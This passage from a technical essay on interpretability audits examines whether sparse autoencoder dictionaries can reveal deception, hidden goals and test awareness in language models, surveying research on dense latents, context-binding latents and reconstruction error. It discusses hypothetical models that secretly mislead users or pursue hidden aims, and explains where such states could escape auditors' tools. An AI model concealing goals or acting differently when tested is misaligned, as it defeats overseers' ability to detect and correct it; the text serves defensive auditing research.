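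Adding more test transcripts helps only if the dictionary is also trained on similar transcripts that are not tests. If an auditor trained a dictionary on test transcripts alone, the variable for whether a transcript is a test would be constant, and the dictionary's bias term would absorb it.

Claude 3 Sonnet is a real example of this dependence on the text. The dictionaries' training text contained no conversations in the "Human" and "Assistant" format that the model uses with its users. Even so, Templeton and colleagues found several latents that fire on a wide variety of prompts in that format. One seems to represent dialogue and the idea of an assistant. When they held it at minus two times its maximum, the model dropped its assistant persona and answered in a more human way. The dictionary had learned this latent from text such as film scripts and interviews. This is encouraging because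 it shows that a dictionary can learn a latent from ordinary text for something that matters throughout a chat. But it could not learn a variable this way if ordinary text contained no equivalent.

### Character traits as averaged differences

Many researchers study personas without a dictionary. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how they work. The method starts from a plain-language description of a trait. It collects activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't, then subtracts one average from the other:

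v = mean(x with the trait) − mean(x without the trait)

Steering along v strengthens or suppresses the trait. Three papers obtain directions for evaluation awareness in much the same way, by contrasting test and deployment contexts: *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026).

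Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, provide the best evidence here that personas account for a large share of the variance in activations. They had three open models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each role's responses. They extracted the main directions along which the roles differed. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, these directions accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. Some of that variance may reflect tone or subject matter, since a ghost and an editor also write differently. Even so, it would be surprising if something that accounts for this much variance were only rarely active.

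The most important direction runs from the default assistant towards characters unlike it. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. This drift supports the idea that a persona is graded, but is weaker evidence that it persists as an internal state. The content of the latest user message predicted the model's next position along this direction well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but hardly predicted the change from the previous response (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message, so the model may largely recompute its persona each turn.

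Averaging also hides whether a trait is dense. A trait that adds 0.1 along some direction on every token would give the same persona vector as one that adds 10 along that direction on 1% of tokens, because both shift the average activation by 0.1. With λ = 1, the idealised dictionary would have no latent for the first trait but would capture the second completely. Heidari and colleagues measure evaluation awareness at the last token of the prompt, so their scores don't show whether it persists through the response either.

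Several papers let us compare trait directions with sparse latents. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a crosscoder, a dictionary that two models share, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They computed three persona vectors for Llama and looked for the closest of the 131,072 latents to each, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that match exactly and 0 for directions at right angles. The best matches were 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination.

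No single latent therefore matched any of the three traits. Based on the squared similarities, the closest latent accounts for only about 14%, 12% and 7% of the three vectors' squared length. The matches still aren't negligible, since the closest of that many random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.07, although real latents are not spread out so evenly.

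Jiralerspong and Bricken then took the latents closest to the sycophancy vector and combined their counterparts in Qwen, weighted by similarity. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made it sycophantic in a very similar way. The group of latents carried enough of the trait to change behaviour, though an auditor looking for a single latent labelled "sycophancy" might not have found one.

Other work has found closer links between traits and individual latents. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) compares responses at opposite ends of a personality trait in matched situations. One latent was active 347 times on highly conscientious responses and 31 times on responses low in conscientiousness, and the gap remained after paraphrasing (349 against 20). The latents for agreeableness and extraversion separated the two ends less sharply. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026)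 uses a dictionary trained on chat data to break trait differences down into ranked lists of latents that promote or suppress the trait.

Sparse dictionaries therefore capture traits at least partly, often through several latents at once. The comparisons don't measure how often those latents fire, so they can't show whether the traits are dense. A poor match can also result from a flawed vector. Evil responses differ from harmless ones in vocabulary and subject as well as character, and a vector computed as a difference of averages mixes all of these together. When Templeton and colleagues subtracted activations for the few examples they had used to identify some of their latents, they couldn't interpret the resulting directions, and most didn't steer the model as expected.

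### Goals that exist only in the weights

A goal might be a conditional policy, a set of rules spread through the model's weights that tend to produce the same outcome, rather than a variable. Smith and colleagues mention a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model has to represent that the user is Alice and then produce a wrong answer, but it doesn't have to represent an aim of misleading her. A large enough collection of such rules could make a model behave as if it had a goal.

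If some goals work like this, a wider dictionary would not reveal them, and neither would a linear probe or any other method that reads only activations. An auditor might still detect a rule's inputs and outputs while it operates. But those would be absent from a transcript where the user has another name, so the auditor would have to test the model's behaviour in many situations or study the weights directly.

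The objection is strongest for narrow reflexes. A model that pursues an aim by new means in unfamiliar situations has to compare options by how well they serve the aim, and it is hard to see how it could do this without representing something about the outcome. Smith and colleagues propose testing for deception in a similar way, by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour adapts. If a dog whines to be let out to play, and keeps whining even when its owner clearly doesn't believe it needs the toilet, it has probably just learned a habit.

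Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, offer some evidence that trained-in dispositions leave traces in activations. They studied ten models that had been narrowly fine-tuned, for example to hold false beliefs, conceal a particular word or behave badly in general. In ordinary crosscoders, nearly all the active latents represented what the original and fine-tuned models had in common. Kassem and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards reconstructing the difference between the original and fine-tuned models, and reserved most of the latents for that difference. With this method, they found latents that could induce or suppress the fine-tuned behaviour. Yet the share of variance explained usually stayed within one or two percentage points of an ordinary crosscoder's.

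These dispositions therefore left traces outside the weights, but the traces were small enough that training with a standard objective could miss them. Kassem and colleagues describe the shifts as both sparse and weak, which is evidence against assuming that every disposition is dense. Narrow fine-tuning may also leave a more distinct trace than a goal that develops gradually during a long training run.

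### Which of the three is most likely to be dense

The ranking below is an inference from these arguments and findings, because none of the studies directly measured how dense deception, goals or situational awareness are. It covers chat and agent transcripts. In general web text, the relevant acts and states of an AI model would all be rare.

Of the three, situational awareness is the most likely to be dense. A variable for whether a conversation is a test would describe the whole conversation, depend on evidence that comes in degrees, and have some value in every transcript. A model's more basic knowledge that it is an assistant talking to a user could also be useful on almost every token it writes. The main reason for doubt is that the model could store such information in a few places and use attention to retrieve it.

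Goals come next and are the most uncertain. A general persona is at least as likely to be dense as awareness of testing, and Lu and colleagues' results are more direct evidence of density than we have for the other candidates. But a hidden aim is different from a persona. A model that secretly aims to promote a brand might represent that aim only when the conversation gives it a chance to do so. If the aim consists of learned reflexes, the model might have no separate variable for it.

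Of the three, deception is the least likely to be dense, because it needs particular content and most replies don't involve it. Sustained concealment is the most likely exception, particularly if the model has to check every sentence against what it is hiding.

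## What the frequently active latents have been found to do

If dense latents do represent a persona or an awareness of testing, they will be among the latents that auditors find hardest to label. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tried to explain such latents, working mostly on Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, a set of dictionaries that Google released for the Gemma 2 models. They first had to check that dense latents reflect something in the model, because dictionary training might produce them as a by-product.

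### Whether training creates the dense latents

Sun and colleagues trained a dictionary on activations from layer 25, the model's last layer, and collected the directions of its dense latents. These directions span a subspace, which is the set of all vectors that one can build by adding them together in any proportions. If P is the matrix that projects an activation onto this subspace, then

x′ = x − Px

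is the activation with the dense part removed. They trained a new dictionary on x′. If training produces dense latents whatever data it receives, the new dictionary should have about as many as the old one. If dense latents come from the activations, it should have few. As a control, they removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents and trained a third dictionary.

Few dense latents reappeared after the dense subspace was removed, while the control dictionary still had many. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't remove dense latents. Their number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

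The control matched the number of latents removed but probably not the amount of variance, since a latent that fires on 30% of tokens usually accounts for much more variance than one that fires on 0.01%. The test therefore doesn't show whether the model has truly dense variables or dictionaries use dense latents wherever activations vary a lot, though the cause is in the activations either way.

An earlier workshop version, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that retraining a dictionary from a different random starting point reproduced the same dense subspace but not the same individual latents. This matters to auditors because a dense latent, and so its label, may be specific to one training run, even though the subspace seems to be a property of the model.

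### Antipodal pairs

In the idealised calculation, a graded variable takes two latents that point in opposite directions. Most of the densest latents in real dictionaries come in such pairs. Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score. Let e_i be the direction that the encoder uses to read latent i, and d_i the direction that the decoder uses to write it. The score is

s_i = max over j ≠ i of cos(e_i, e_j) · cos(d_i, d_j)

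For a perfectly opposite pair, both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend also held in GPT-2 small and for two common dictionary designs, TopK and JumpReLU. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless its strength passes a learned threshold.

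According to the workshop version, the two latents in a pair never fire together. A pair therefore works like a single signed variable, with one latent for positive values and the other for negative values. An auditor who reads the two labels separately could take them for unrelated concepts. Each latent's density also understates how often the model uses the variable. If each latent fires on 40% of tokens, the model uses the variable on 80%.

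Some dense latents also point along the dictionary's bias, as one would expect of variables that are nearly always on.

### Position, grammar, spelling and confidence

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents in the Gemma Scope dictionaries into six classes, with an automated test for each:

| Class | What its latents follow | Cutoff for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4 in either direction |
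| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | AUC above 0.75 |
| Context-binding | The topic that the text is currently on | Over 75% of changes under steering go the intended way |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share it |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 0.2 of the encoder direction's length lies there |
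| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

To find position latents, the researchers took 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens and compared the activation along each latent's direction with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. Latents for position within a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, and latents for position in the whole text appeared throughout the model. One paragraph latent did not respond to extra line breaks they had inserted, so it seems to track real paragraphs. It makes sense for position latents to be active often, because a model needs information about how far through a sentence it is whenever it predicts the next token.

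Meaningful-word latents occur mainly in early layers. For many of them, the type of word predicted whether the latent fired, with an AUC of about 0.8 on 10,000 sentences with part-of-speech tags (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

Alphabet latents become dense only at the last layer, layer 25. The unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token, so multiplying a latent's direction by W_U shows which tokens the latent promotes or suppresses. At this layer, 114 latents passed the alphabet test, and 21 of them were dense, making up 20% of the layer's dense latents. One of these dense latents fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R.

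Nullspace latents lie partly in the ten directions that W_U almost ignores. Only 0.4% of the latents at layer 25 passed this test, but three quarters of those were dense, and they made up 40% of the layer's dense latents. It may seem odd that a model would use directions with so little effect on its scores. The explanation lies in a normalisation step just before W_U, which divides the activation by its overall size. Suppose the activation is a + n, where a determines the scores and n is at right angles to it and has no direct effect. The scores are then proportional to

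W_U a / √(‖a‖² + ‖n‖²)

Lengthening n shrinks all the scores by the same factor, which makes the prediction less certain. If n grows from zero to the length of a, every score shrinks to about 71% of its original value. In a choice between two tokens whose scores initially differ by 2, the probability of the more likely token falls from 88% to 80%.

Sun and colleagues found one antipodal pair that fits this account. Its activation correlated strongly with the entropy of the output, which measures how spread out the model's predictions are. Removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy, but much less when the researchers held the normalisation factor fixed. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, and the researchers can only speculate about what those do.

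The principal-component class explains its latents less well than the other classes do, because the test for it identifies a latent's direction but not what the latent represents. An antipodal pair of latents reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, but Sun and colleagues describe these latents as generally not immediately interpretable.

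### Latents whose meaning changes with the text

Context-binding latents matter most to an auditor because they carry content rather than grammar or position. They occur in the middle layers and fire on long runs of consecutive tokens. Each one fires on a specific topic within a text, but the topic changes from text to text. For example, in one document, two opposite latents at layer 12 fired on different topics, one on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another document, one of the same two latents fired on healthcare and the other on a press conference. The active latent in a pair often switches when the main topic changes.

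Sun and colleagues propose that such a pair works as a register in which the model records which of the topics in the current text is active. The word "former" is similar in that it always does the same job, but what it refers to depends on the sentence before it.

They tested this idea by steering. The procedure for each pair was:

1. Give the model a web text of at least 400 tokens, and collect the phrases in it on which each latent fires for at least five tokens in a row.
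2. Let the model continue the text without steering. Ask another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the continuation is closer to the phrases for the first latent or for the second, or whether this is unclear.
3. Remove both latents' directions from the activation, add one of them back at twice the strength it had reached in that text, and generate and judge a new continuation.
4. Count the cases where steering changed the verdict, and work out the share that changed in the intended direction.

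The changes went the intended way 81.5% of the time for one pair at layer 13 and 76.5% for one at layer 12, compared with about half if steering only added noise. Steering therefore moved the continuation towards whatever topic the latent had stood for in that particular text.

The researchers then asked the judge to compare continuations with phrases on which the same latents had fired in other texts. For the 11 pairs with the best steering results, 2% to 5% of verdicts had been unclear when the phrases came from the same text, but 53% to 80% were unclear when they came from other texts. A continuation about healthcare doesn't resemble a passage about a casino or one about finding a buyer, even though the same pair of latents fires on all three.

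This supports the register account but doesn't prove it, because a latent might have a fixed but very abstract meaning, such as "the item under discussion", that a judge would struggle to recognise across subjects. Sun and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out. Choosing the 11 pairs for their success within a text also makes the contrast larger than it would be for a typical pair. A stricter test would run the same comparison on latents with well-established fixed meanings and check that the judge's verdicts stay clear.

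Whichever account is right, the usual way of labelling latents fails for these latents because it relies on what examples from many texts have in common. When Sun and colleagues used five examples from different texts for one latent, the descriptions were vague, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". When all five examples came from the same text, the descriptions were about specific subjects, including the band Greta Van Fleet, childhood trauma and totalitarian ideologies. Each of these may be accurate for its own text but would be wrong as a general label.

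An auditor who searches labels for "deception" would therefore miss a context-binding latent, even in a transcript where it marked the passages in which the model conceals something. Adding more transcripts might not help. Suppose that in half of the transcripts a pair's signed value is +1 while a model conceals something and −1 otherwise, and that the signs are reversed in the other half. The value separates concealment from everything else perfectly within each transcript, but the average difference across all the transcripts is zero, and a linear probe that used only this direction would do no better than chance. This example is hypothetical, since Sun and colleagues did not look for concealment or test whether signs reverse in this way.

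Such latents may hide less than this suggests, because a register is useful to the model only if the model also stores what each value stands for. Ordinary sparse latents might hold that information. In the casino text, other latents may well have fired on gambling, and an auditor could have read their labels. A context-binding pair would then hide only which topic was current.

The practical remedy is to relabel these latents for each transcript, using only passages from that transcript, and then check the labels by steering. This takes far more work than looking up a stored label. An auditor would also have to do it in the layers that audits tend to read. Anthropic's dictionary for Claude Mythos Preview was about two thirds of the way through that model. The equivalent depth in Gemma 2 2B is around layer 17, which contains one of the 11 pairs.

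### How much of the dense subspace the classes explain

Sun and colleagues say they explained less than half of the dense latents. They did most of the analysis on one small model, with one dictionary size and one level of sparsity for each layer. They also suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features rather than single dense variables.

Even the latents that Sun and colleagues classified may not match the model's own variables. If the model uses two dense variables with perpendicular directions u and v, a dictionary can reconstruct them as well with latents along u + v and u − v as with latents along u and v. For rare variables, the sparsity penalty would discourage this mixing, because coding either variable would take two active latents instead of one. But if both variables are in use on nearly every token, two latents have to be active anyway, so the penalty hardly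 distinguishes between the options. Sun and colleagues think this kind of mixing may be why the latents that track sentences were hard to tell apart from those that track paragraphs.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well even when its latents don't match the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment on artificial data with known features, in which the dictionaries explained 71% of the variance but recovered only the most frequent features.

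Some evidence comes from larger models, but it covers only the principal-component class. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK dictionaries on the middle layers of ten models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B. They looked for latents closely aligned with the first principal component, using nearly the same cutoff as Sun and colleagues. Gemma 2 2B had two, which fits the antipodal pair. Four other models had one each, and five had none.

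Each of the ten dictionaries also contained between 38 and 106 latents that were only partly aligned with this component, and these almost never recurred when Delisle and Tan retrained the dictionary. They trace this to a known confound, a few activations with extremely large values that dominate the variance. The same kind of structure can therefore appear as a neat pair of latents in one model and as dozens of unstable ones in another, so an auditor can't assume that the classes from Gemma 2 2B will carry over.

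### The case for penalising dense latents

In a 2025 research post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for training dictionaries without dense latents. They start from the observation that the standard sparsity penalty puts no special pressure on these latents. It penalizes the average number of active latents, which is the sum of all the p_i, where p_i is the density of latent i. One latent that fires on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to this sum, and so do 500 latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens, so the penalty is the same in both cases.

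They added a second term that grows with the square of the density. Up to a constant, the new penalty is

Σ p_i (1 + p_i / p₀)

where p₀ sets the density at which the extra term starts to matter. With p₀ = 0.1, a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens pays only 1% more than before, while one that fires on 50% pays six times as much.

The researchers tested the penalty on a larger, chat-tuned model, Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents. The penalty removed most of the dense latents and made reconstruction at a given sparsity only slightly worse. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each latent and then predict its activations on new text from the description. The scores showed no clear pattern when all latents counted equally. The new dictionaries tended to score better than ones trained with the ordinary penalty when each latent was weighted by how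 often it fires.

Their argument for weighting also applies to safety audits. In a hypothetical dictionary, nearly all latents could represent specific pairs of adjacent words while a small group of dense latents reconstructs everything else. An unweighted average would make this dictionary look highly interpretable, even though most of the content would be in the latents that nobody understands. In the JumpReLU dictionaries trained with either the ordinary penalty or the new one, latents that fired more often tended to have lower scores.

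Lower density doesn't necessarily mean that anyone understands the variable better. If a latent that fires on 50% of tokens is split into 50 latents that each fire on a different 1%, the total penalty drops from 3 to 0.55 (with p₀ = 0.1), but the dictionary's reconstruction stays the same. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues raise this possibility and say that it would hide the problem without solving it. They also say that dense latents might be meaningful directions that researchers have not yet interpreted. A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the post on this penalty, objected that splitting could take dictionaries further from the model's own features even as scores improved, and one of the researchers replied that this was quite plausible.

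The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, and Rajamanoharan is an author on both. The retraining test, which concerns the activations, is good evidence that the dense subspace is part of the model, while the interpretability scores, which concern individual latents, are good evidence that dense latents are hard to describe. Both can be true if dictionaries capture a real subspace using badly chosen directions. In that case the penalty might make a dictionary easier to read, but it would not remove the dense variables from the model.

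Google has since built a similar penalty into dictionaries that other researchers use. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including the chat-tuned versions. Google DeepMind released them in December 2025, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the extra penalty prevented high-frequency features from forming. An auditor using these dictionaries will find few dense latents, but that doesn't show that Gemma 3 has few dense variables. If Gemma 3 has the kind of dense subspace found in Gemma 2 2B, the dictionary must either divide that subspace among rarer latents or leave it in the reconstruction error.

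### How far the explained classes reduce the worry

Most of the classes that Sun and colleagues identified track routine information, namely the model's position in the text, the type of word it is reading, the first letter of the next token and how confident its prediction should be. A model needs this information on almost every token, which explains some of the density without any hidden aim. Before this work, an auditor could say little about why dense latents exist. The results make a benign explanation more likely for any particular dense latent.

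But the classified latents aren't a random sample. Latents that follow position, part of speech or first letter were the easiest to identify, because a short program can check for those properties. A variable for a persona, or for signs that the model is being tested, would have failed all of those checks and stayed among the unexplained latents, however common it was. So it isn't safe to assume that the unexplained majority is bookkeeping too.

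The evidence is also limited because Sun and colleagues measured the latents on general text such as web pages, not on chats or agent transcripts. If Gemma 2 2B had a variable for whether it was being tested, that variable would probably have stayed almost constant on such text, and the dictionary's bias could have absorbed it. They ran no tests for deception, goals or situational awareness, so we can't tell from their results whether any of these is among the dense latents they left unexplained.

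## The reconstruction error: its size, its make-up and its effect on behaviour

An auditor can look up the texts on which a dense latent fires, but the reconstruction error has no latents to look up or label. Researchers instead study the error, x − x̂, directly. Much of this work is about whether larger dictionaries would remove the error, and what the model loses if they don't.

### How the error falls as dictionaries grow

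Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of many sizes on GPT-4's activations and looked for a formula that relates the error to the number of latents, n. The simplest candidate is a power law, on which every tenfold increase in n divides the error by the same factor. A large enough dictionary could then make the error as small as anyone liked. But a formula with an extra constant fitted much better:

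error = α·n^β + e

Here β is negative, so the first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, while e stays the same however many latents there are.

They then fitted a single formula to dictionaries that varied both in n and in k, the number of latents active on each token. The part that doesn't depend on n is

e(k) = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

For k = 128, the full formula gives the following fractions of variance unexplained:

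| Number of latents | Predicted fraction of variance unexplained |
|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.34 |
| 16 million | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0.18 |

The last two rows extrapolate beyond any dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained, and they use rounded coefficients. If the formula holds, going from 16 million latents to a billion would remove only about an eighth of the error. Doubling k, the number of active latents, lowers the constant by only about 6%. The formula also fails for large k, where reconstruction becomes trivial and the description is no longer short.

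Gao and colleagues had not been sure that there would be a constant. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure besides sparse features, with unstructured noise as the extreme case. Pure noise would be harmless from an auditor's point of view, but weak graded variables might not be. A sparsity penalty tends to leave such variables in the error, and they could produce the same bend in the curve as noise, so we can't tell from the fit which is responsible. The fit also doesn't establish that the constant is permanent, because a very slow decline looks much like a floor over a limited range.

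Two further details matter for audits. Within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as latents were added. All the experiments used 64-token passages, which are too short to contain anything that builds up over a long conversation.

### What a single percentage can hide

The fraction of variance unexplained is an average over directions, weighted by how much the activations vary along each one. Delisle and Tan show that this average can mislead when a few extremely large activations dominate the variance. In the middle layers of their ten models, the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. A dictionary that reproduces this one direction gets an excellent score, however badly it reconstructs the others.

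Let w be the component's share of the variance. If the dictionary makes almost no error along the component, then

fraction unexplained elsewhere ≈ total fraction unexplained / (1 − w)

For Qwen 2.5 7B, the dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. The unexplained share was about 890 times larger outside the first component than in the total. Across models, the standard dictionaries with 64 active latents left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

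Delisle and Tan also tried to fix this by removing the component from the activations, training the dictionary on what was left, and adding the component back afterwards. This cut the error outside the component by about a third for Qwen, but by less than 5% for the other models they tested. So the large activations distort the score in all of these models, but cause much of the error itself in only some.

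Dictionaries other researchers use are less severely affected. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained fraction of variance outside the first component is about 2.1 times the overall unexplained fraction, and normalising activations before training largely avoids the problem in some other dictionaries. An auditor told that a dictionary explains 99% of the variance should still ask how much of the variance outside the first component it explains.

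### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what makes up the variance that a dictionary leaves unexplained, which they call "dark matter". They used published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded about 247,000 activations on general text. They skipped the first 200 tokens of each text because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. They then fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of the activations and tested them on the rest.

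They first predicted the size of the error, ‖x − x̂‖², from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The prediction accounted for 70% to 95% of the variance in error size in their main comparisons, but was less accurate in the first and last few layers. Some tokens are therefore consistently hard to reconstruct, and can be identified from their activations. The tokens that were hard to reconstruct with smaller dictionaries were mostly hard with larger ones too.

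They next tried to predict the error vector itself, by finding the matrix B that minimises the average of

‖Bx − (x − x̂)‖²

Depending on the dictionary, Bx accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. This splits the error into two parts:

x − x̂ = Bx + r

Bx is the linear error, and the remainder, r, is the nonlinear error.

A fixed matrix could not predict a dictionary's errors if they were haphazard, so a high score means that the dictionary consistently fails to reproduce certain directions. Engels and colleagues had to rule out a less interesting explanation, that dictionaries tend to produce reconstructions that are too short. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. If this shortening alone explained the score, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but the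 measured similarity was about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues compared dictionaries of different widths with about the same L0 at a middle layer of each Gemma model. As the dictionaries grew, the nonlinear error stayed a roughly constant share of the activation's variance, so nearly all the improvement came from a reduction in the linear error. They infer that the linear error contains the features for which a dictionary has no latent yet. Their fitted curve levels off above the nonlinear error, which suggests that even a very wide dictionary would leave some linear error.

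This picture assumes that the trends continue past the largest dictionaries available. It also fits some layers less well. At several, the nonlinear error shrank somewhat as the dictionaries got wider, although there were too few dictionaries at those layers to be confident about this.

Training on more relevant text also seems to reduce mainly the linear part of the error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B with dictionaries for the same model trained only on clinical text. The clinical dictionaries left a smaller error, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. A dictionary trained on chat and agent transcripts would probably also have a smaller error on such text, but not a negligible one.

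### Whether the nonlinear part is a different kind of structure

Engels and colleagues suspected that the nonlinear error contains few ordinary features that the dictionary merely has no latent for. One of their tests used squared length. If a vector is a sum of on/off features whose directions are at right angles, each active feature adds a fixed amount to the vector's squared length, so a linear map should be able to predict the squared length from the vector. This worked almost perfectly for whole activations and well for the linear error, but noticeably less well for the nonlinear error.

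They also took a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with about 16,000 latents, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, and trained a new dictionary on each error. After about 100 million tokens, the new dictionaries left 0.54 of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 0.59 for the nonlinear error. Llama 3.1 70B then described 1,000 latents from each new dictionary and used the descriptions to predict where the latents would fire. Its predictions were about five percentage points better for the linear error.

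Both differences are in the direction Engels and colleagues expected, but they are small. A dictionary could still account for about 41% of the variance in the nonlinear error, so this part has some regularity, though perhaps only in that it favours certain directions. The interpretability scores are also weak evidence, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, dictionaries whose directions barely moved from their random starting points have scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common measures.

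The encoder might also create the nonlinear error by choosing latents badly. To test this, Engels and colleagues replaced the single-pass encoder with a slower search that looks for a better combination of the same latents for each activation. The total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed, so a better encoder wouldn't remove it.

Dictionaries at other points in the model helped a little more. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the outputs of dictionaries on the components that feed into the layer predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. So some of what one dictionary misses may be visible in the labelled latents of another.

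### What linear predictability does not show

The linear error remains hard to interpret, because the matrix B produces only a vector of thousands of unlabelled numbers. B shows that the missing information lies along consistent directions, but researchers cannot tell from it whether that information concerns punctuation or the chance that the conversation is a test.

The idealised dictionary from the earlier calculation shows what kinds of variable could end up in each part. It codes a graded Gaussian variable s only when s² exceeds λ, so the error along the variable's direction is s on the remaining tokens and zero when a latent fires. The share of this error that a linear map can predict works out as

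R² = (variance of s left in the error) / (total variance of s)

In the earlier example with a variance of 0.1, nearly all of the variable stays in the error, so about 98% of that error is linear. In the example with a variance of 1, the dictionary captures most of the variable, so only about 20% of the error counts as linear, even though the model still stores the variable along a single direction.

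Under these assumptions, variables that the dictionary barely captures leave linear error, and variables that it partly captures leave mostly nonlinear error. The split therefore reflects the dictionary's behaviour as well as the model's. A linear probe may still detect a variable that contributes to the nonlinear error, and an auditor has no grounds for assuming that either part is safe to ignore.

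Engels and colleagues worry that some of the nonlinear error consists of nonlinear transformations of other features, which a dictionary might never learn, no matter how wide it is.

As with labels, reading something from an activation doesn't show that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that runs from a feature being present to an explanation of the network's computation. Predicting the error supports only a claim near the bottom of this scale.

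### Whether the model uses what the dictionary leaves out

The usual test replaces the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. The result depends heavily on the baseline. The GPT-4 dictionary did badly when Gao and colleagues expressed the loss in pretraining compute, but it preserved 98.2% of prediction quality by a more common measure. On that measure, a model whose activations at that layer are all set to zero scores 0%. Such a model predicts so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

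Engels and colleagues tested which part of the error matters by adding either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and measuring how much of the lost prediction quality returned. Each part restored roughly as much as its size would suggest, with perhaps slightly more for the linear error. Both parts therefore affect later layers. This result is an average over ordinary text, so it does not show whether the model uses either part for deception or for recognising tests.

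Researchers also debate whether dictionary errors are unusually damaging. In a 2024 post, *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee compared these errors with random changes of the same size to the activation. According to Engels and colleagues, the dictionary's errors harmed predictions more. This suggested that dictionaries were systematically losing something important.

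Later that year, Heimersheim and Mendel questioned the comparison in a follow-up post, as did Lee and Heimersheim in another. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so a completely random direction mostly moves an activation in ways it rarely moves on real text, and the model may well be less sensitive to such changes. When they instead used a baseline that moved activations along the difference between two randomly chosen real activations, the extra harm disappeared.

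The replies weaken the claim that dictionary errors are especially harmful, but they don't show that the errors are harmless, since one would expect a step towards the activation for some unrelated text to matter too. Gao and colleagues and Engels and colleagues both found that prediction gets worse when the error is left out, which is consistent with both sides of the debate.

### A small component with a large effect

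All of these tests average over many tokens and many kinds of information, but an auditor cares about particular variables. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 report by Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic, provides the clearest evidence that part of a model's activations can have far more influence than its share of the variance suggests. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

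The report introduces the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change to the activation affects the model's final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. This gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in the activation. Moving the activation along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token, now or later. Typically only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. The J-space component of an activation is the part that can be reproduced by combining a small number of these directions, and it never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

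In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They had a vector for each concept, calculated from the model's activations when asked about that concept, with the average for 100 other concepts subtracted. They split each vector into its J-space component, which held a median of 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, and the remainder. They then swapped the model's chosen item for another one, using only one of the two parts:

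- Swapping the J-space component brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials.
- Swapping the remainder did so in 5% of trials.

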